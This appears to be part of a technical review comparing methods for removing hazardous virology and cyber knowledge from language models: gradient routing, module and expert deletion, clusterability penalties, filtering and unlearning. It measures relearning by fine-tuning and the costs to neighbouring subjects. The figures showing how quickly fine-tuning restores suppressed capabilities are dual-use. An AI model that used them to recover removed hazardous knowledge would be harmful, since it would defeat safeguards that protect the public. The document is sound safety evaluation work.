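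The methods differ more fundamentally in when they need labels. Labels available before training help determine where the network stores virology, whereas labels added afterwards can help find it but cannot, on their own, move it. A developer who has labels only after training must either train again, as REX does, or rely on the original training having put the hazard in a part that can be deleted. More labels would not settle whether clusters, document pools or sources will match the hazards that people later worry about, because that disagreement is about how networks organise knowledge.

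## Is the capability removed, and what does the rest of the model lose?

A model usually predicts the text of virology papers badly right after the developer deletes its virology module. This is weak evidence that the capability is gone, because the model may have stopped producing the right words without losing much of what it learned.

Loss can rise sharply after deletion even if the capability has not been thoroughly removed. Suppose the next word in a paper is a virology term. Before deletion, the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right term and a total of 0.4 to all other virology terms. After deletion, both figures are 0.004. The loss on this word rises from 0.9 to 5.5, but the right term is still as likely as all the other virology terms combined. If nothing else has changed, adding one constant to the scores of all virology terms would restore the original prediction.

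Shilov and colleagues guarded against this by fitting a correction to the model's output scores after deletion, before measuring the loss. They also checked that the loss rose broadly across biology words, since a few extreme values could have produced the same average. In GRAM, by contrast, Roland and colleagues found that the extra loss fell mainly on a small set of specialised words. Removing virology knowledge should raise the loss on those words, but it also means that an average over all words is a poor measure of what a user could still get from the model.

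A relearning test is harder to pass. The tester fine-tunes the model on some forget data and measures how much of the capability returns. The result depends on the amount of data and the number of steps, so the tester also fine-tunes a filtered model in the same way. If the model with the deleted module recovers faster, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

### Relearning after routing

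Shilov and colleagues removed biology from their Wikipedia model with SGTM, their two filters, and RMU, the unlearning method that REX uses for its clean-up. They then fine-tuned each version on equal parts biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method of removal | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
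| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The test allowed a lot of data, since 92 million tokens is about two thirds of the biology in the original training corpus. SGTM lasted as long as the strict filter and seven times as long as RMU.

A model may also relearn more slowly simply because it is weaker overall, and SGTM had left its model somewhat worse at general subjects. To check for this effect, Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models from earlier in their training, when they were no better at the retained subjects than the SGTM model. In the later stages, the SGTM model recovered at the same rate as the weakly filtered one. SGTM's tie with the strict filter therefore slightly overstates its resistance to relearning, but the large gap between SGTM and RMU remains.

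Roland and colleagues fix the amount of data instead and record the best performance that fine-tuning reaches. Their unlearning baseline, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next words whenever it processes forget data. On the children's stories, they fine-tuned each model on 128 passages from every removed topic. The scores are compute ratios on those topics:

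| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering recovered by the same small amount, while MaxEnt returned almost to the level of a model with no unlearning. LoRA's scores were low partly because its model was worse at all stories.

Results were similar in the 800-million-parameter models for virology and the other three realistic domains. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. All the training data in these tests had correct labels, the condition that suits filtering best.

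The fine-tuning set was small, however, with about half a million tokens from each domain, or 1.3 per cent of what the original training run had used. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited adversary, and that someone with much more data or compute should expect to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model. They also used the same sample size for every model. For a 5-billion-parameter model, that would be only about 0.2 per cent of the domain's training text, so some of the extra resistance they saw in larger models comes from the test's design.

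Ghosal and colleagues tested their NULLs design by fine-tuning on one part of the Harry Potter books and measuring the loss on another part. This test needs a comparison with a model retrained without the books, because fine-tuning on one part teaches any model names that help it predict the other. With the books' sinks off, the NULLs model relearned the books about as quickly as the retrained model learned them. An ordinary transformer that had unlearned the books with NPO, a common method, recovered within ten steps. Prompts designed to extract the books' text also worked no better on the NULLs model than on the retrained one.

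This result is as good as the developer could hope for, but the books are an easy target because hardly anything else in the training data depends on knowing who teaches at Hogwarts. Much of medicine, by contrast, depends on knowing how viruses behave.

### Ordinary fine-tuning after REX

Jin and colleagues tested whether removal survives the kind of fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. They trained each model on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, after taking out the life-science material. The models saw almost no biology during this stage, so a large rise in the hazardous-biology score has to come mainly from knowledge already in the weights.

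The scores are for WMDP-Bio, on which guessing gives 25 per cent. Each cell shows the score before and after fine-tuning.

| Procedure | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX, experts deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

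RMU was the strongest of nine unlearning baselines on Qwen3.5 before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning then removed seven eighths of its effect. The last row shows Jin and colleagues' main result, in which REX kept 80 per cent of its effect on Qwen3.5. They put the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. Their explanation is that the router sends biology-related text to those experts, so most of what fine-tuning revives is in the part they then delete.

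Only the developer can do this, because only the developer has the removable experts. Anyone who downloads the public version has to fine-tune it without them, and the third row is the closest match to that situation. REX kept only 40 per cent of its effect on Qwen3.5 in that row. The relevant result for a released model is therefore the rise to 63.0, not the rise to 42.8.

The third row also helps separate the effect of deletion from that of the clean-up that follows it. Deleting the experts alone lowered the score to 62.9 on Qwen3.5 and 64.3 on Intern-S2. Fine-tuning after the clean-up brought the scores back to 63.0 and 64.6, so it seems to have undone the clean-up but not the effect of the deletion. On Gemma 4 and in all three cybersecurity runs, the scores after fine-tuning stayed well below the level from deletion alone, so the clean-up partly lasted.

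These figures cannot be ranked against those for SGTM and GRAM because Jin and colleagues worked with finished models and did not compare them with versions trained without hazardous biology. Their fine-tuning data also contained no hazardous biology, so the results describe accidental recovery rather than deliberate relearning.

### Clusterability penalties

None of the experiments with clusterability penalties in earlier sections included a relearning test. Golechha and colleagues switched clusters on and off, which measures performance straight after deletion.

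The penalty has therefore not failed the test, and it could arguably pass. If one cluster held all the virology knowledge, deleting that cluster would remove the weights that store the knowledge, just as deleting a GRAM module does. But if a second cluster held a copy, as in the earlier toy model, fine-tuning could quickly restore the capability by strengthening that copy. The OFF intervention could easily miss a weak copy, but a relearning test would probably reveal it.

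Routing has matched data filtering in relearning tests on small models, but nobody knows whether a clusterability penalty would do better than RMU. This is a serious gap in the evidence for comparing the penalty with routing. A fair test would train two networks with the penalty, one on all the data and one on the data without virology. It would then delete the virology cluster from the first network and fine-tune both on the same virology papers.

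### The cost to the rest of the model

The table sets out what each method costs in performance on retained subjects, in parameters and in training compute.

| Method | Performance on retained subjects | Extra parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, 800 million parameters | Compute ratio of 0.99 on general text | A separate model for each version | One full run for each version |
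| SGTM, 254 million parameters | Equivalent to 95% of normal compute on distant subjects, 62% on medicine, chemistry and the environment | None, but it reserves part of every layer | One full run |
| GRAM, 800 million parameters | Close to filtering | Four modules of 49 million each | One full run for all versions |
| NULLs, 1 billion parameters | 56.0% on four general tests, against 55.5% for an ordinary model | None compared with an ordinary model of equal size | One full run |
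| REX on Qwen3.5, biology | MMLU falls from 82.4% to 77.2% | 8 experts per layer added to 256, deleted before release | 273 million tokens of further training, plus the clean-up |
| Clusterability penalty | Little change in image classifiers, worse chemistry results in Gemma-1B | None | One full run or a fine-tuning run, plus a cheap calculation at each step |

The performance figures cannot be compared directly, because a compute ratio of 0.95 and a five-point fall on a multiple-choice test measure different things, and the models differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred. The compute figures also have different starting points. REX appears to need little compute because its figure excludes the original model's training.

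GRAM's modules add about 197 million parameters in total, roughly a quarter of the size of the ordinary model, but with one module on, the MLPs are only 10 per cent wider than usual. Roland and colleagues kept the compute equal by training GRAM on slightly less data. GRAM saves compute over filtering only if the developer needs several versions of the model. A developer who needs one public version and none for vetted users could filter the data in a single run and avoid a lot of engineering. Roland and colleagues warn that GRAM would take significant effort to use in production.

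With unlearning, a developer who wants several versions of a model needs to store a separate copy for each combination of capabilities. In one test, MaxEnt therefore required five times as many stored parameters as the baseline.

General averages can also hide a large loss in one area. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity capability from Gemma 4, the model's MMLU score fell by 2.4 points, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71.4 to 53.6 per cent. Instruction training brought the GSM8K score back up to 69.9 per cent.

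The performance lost to clusterability is harder to determine. Golechha and colleagues report that Gemma-1B did worse on chemistry questions but give no figure in their text. They conclude elsewhere that smaller circuits did not reduce overall performance, which can hardly apply to Gemma. For single layers of GPT-2, they increased clusterability only until performance began to drop, so those results show how clusterable a layer can become without losing performance, but not how much a stronger separation would reduce it.

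### When the same facts serve both purposes

Some of the loss on neighbouring subjects may be unavoidable. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which in rare cases changes as it spreads and regains the ability to cause paralysis. Laboratories that watch for this need to know which genetic changes separate the weakened strain from the dangerous one. The same knowledge could help someone undo the weakening on purpose.

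Suppose that a network has learned these facts, and the developer deletes its virology module. What happens depends on where the facts were:

| Where the network learned the facts | Help with monitoring the vaccine | Help with undoing the weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Virology module only | Lost | Lost |
| Rest of the network only | Kept | Kept |
| Both | Kept | Kept |

No row keeps the first use and removes the second. Neither better labels nor a cleaner division into clusters would change this, because the same paper supports both uses. Filtering has the same problem, since the developer must drop the paper or train on it.

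A developer is in a better position when the harmful use also needs facts that the useful one does not. The developer can then remove only those facts, and the shared knowledge that remains may not be enough to cause harm. Virologists would have to judge how often this is true in their field, and none of these experiments tests it.

Researchers who favour routing accept this limit. The first limitation Roland and colleagues list is that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a hazardous capability overlaps heavily with useful ones. Shilov and colleagues write that the harmful and beneficial uses of many concepts are entangled. They expected any removal of biology to make a model worse at medicine and chemistry, and even their weak filter did so, although it kept every article on those two subjects.

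When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology in the REX experiments, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the fall in the MMLU score, though they make up only 15 per cent of the questions. On Qwen3.5, the overall score fell by 5.2 points, which implies a loss of roughly 20 to 26 points in those subjects.

Some of this loss may be necessary for lasting removal. Jin and colleagues compared full REX with its clean-up step alone, using Intern-S2, and found similar scores on hazardous biology, 29.6 and 33.3 per cent respectively. On the ten neighbouring subjects, however, the model scored 68.2 per cent after full REX and 85.8 after the clean-up alone, while the scores on all other subjects were within a point of each other. The clean-up alone seems much better until someone fine-tunes the model. Its hazardous-biology score then rose to 81.0, against 64.6 for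 REX with the experts deleted beforehand. Jin and colleagues infer that the clean-up only suppressed answers to the test, while deletion removed knowledge of the whole area. This is plausible, but a medical student using the public version would still notice its weaker performance on neighbouring subjects.

Access control makes the problem less severe. A laboratory that monitors polio vaccine could apply for the version with the virology module and lose nothing. But access control does not help members of the public whose ordinary medical questions depend on the same virology facts.

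### Training the model to follow instructions

The SGTM, GRAM and NULLs models in these experiments only continue text. A commercial model also learns to answer requests through instruction tuning, and often goes through reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers. Roland and colleagues do not know whether this later training would weaken GRAM's separation, and they think it could instead strengthen it.

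Tuning the model could weaken the separation. If the developer tunes it with the virology module off, and the examples include questions about viruses, the core has to learn to answer them. If the module is on and the core can also change, the core may come to rely on the module and work less well without it. Using the labels to mask gradients during tuning might prevent both problems, but nobody has reported trying this with GRAM.

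Ghosal and colleagues say the same question is open for NULLs, and suggest adding a penalty during later training for moving knowledge out of the sinks.

REX offers some evidence that a separation between modules can survive instruction tuning, at least when the instructions leave out biology. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on instructions, without any masks. Deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP-Bio score on Qwen3.5 by 48.4 points before this training and by 38.9 points after it. On Gemma 4, the drop hardly changed, from 37.4 to 35.1 points.

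The result may not carry over to GRAM. REX's router learned to send biology-related text to the removable experts and kept doing so during tuning. GRAM has no router, so the developer would have to choose which modules to run for each instruction, including the many that are only partly about virology.
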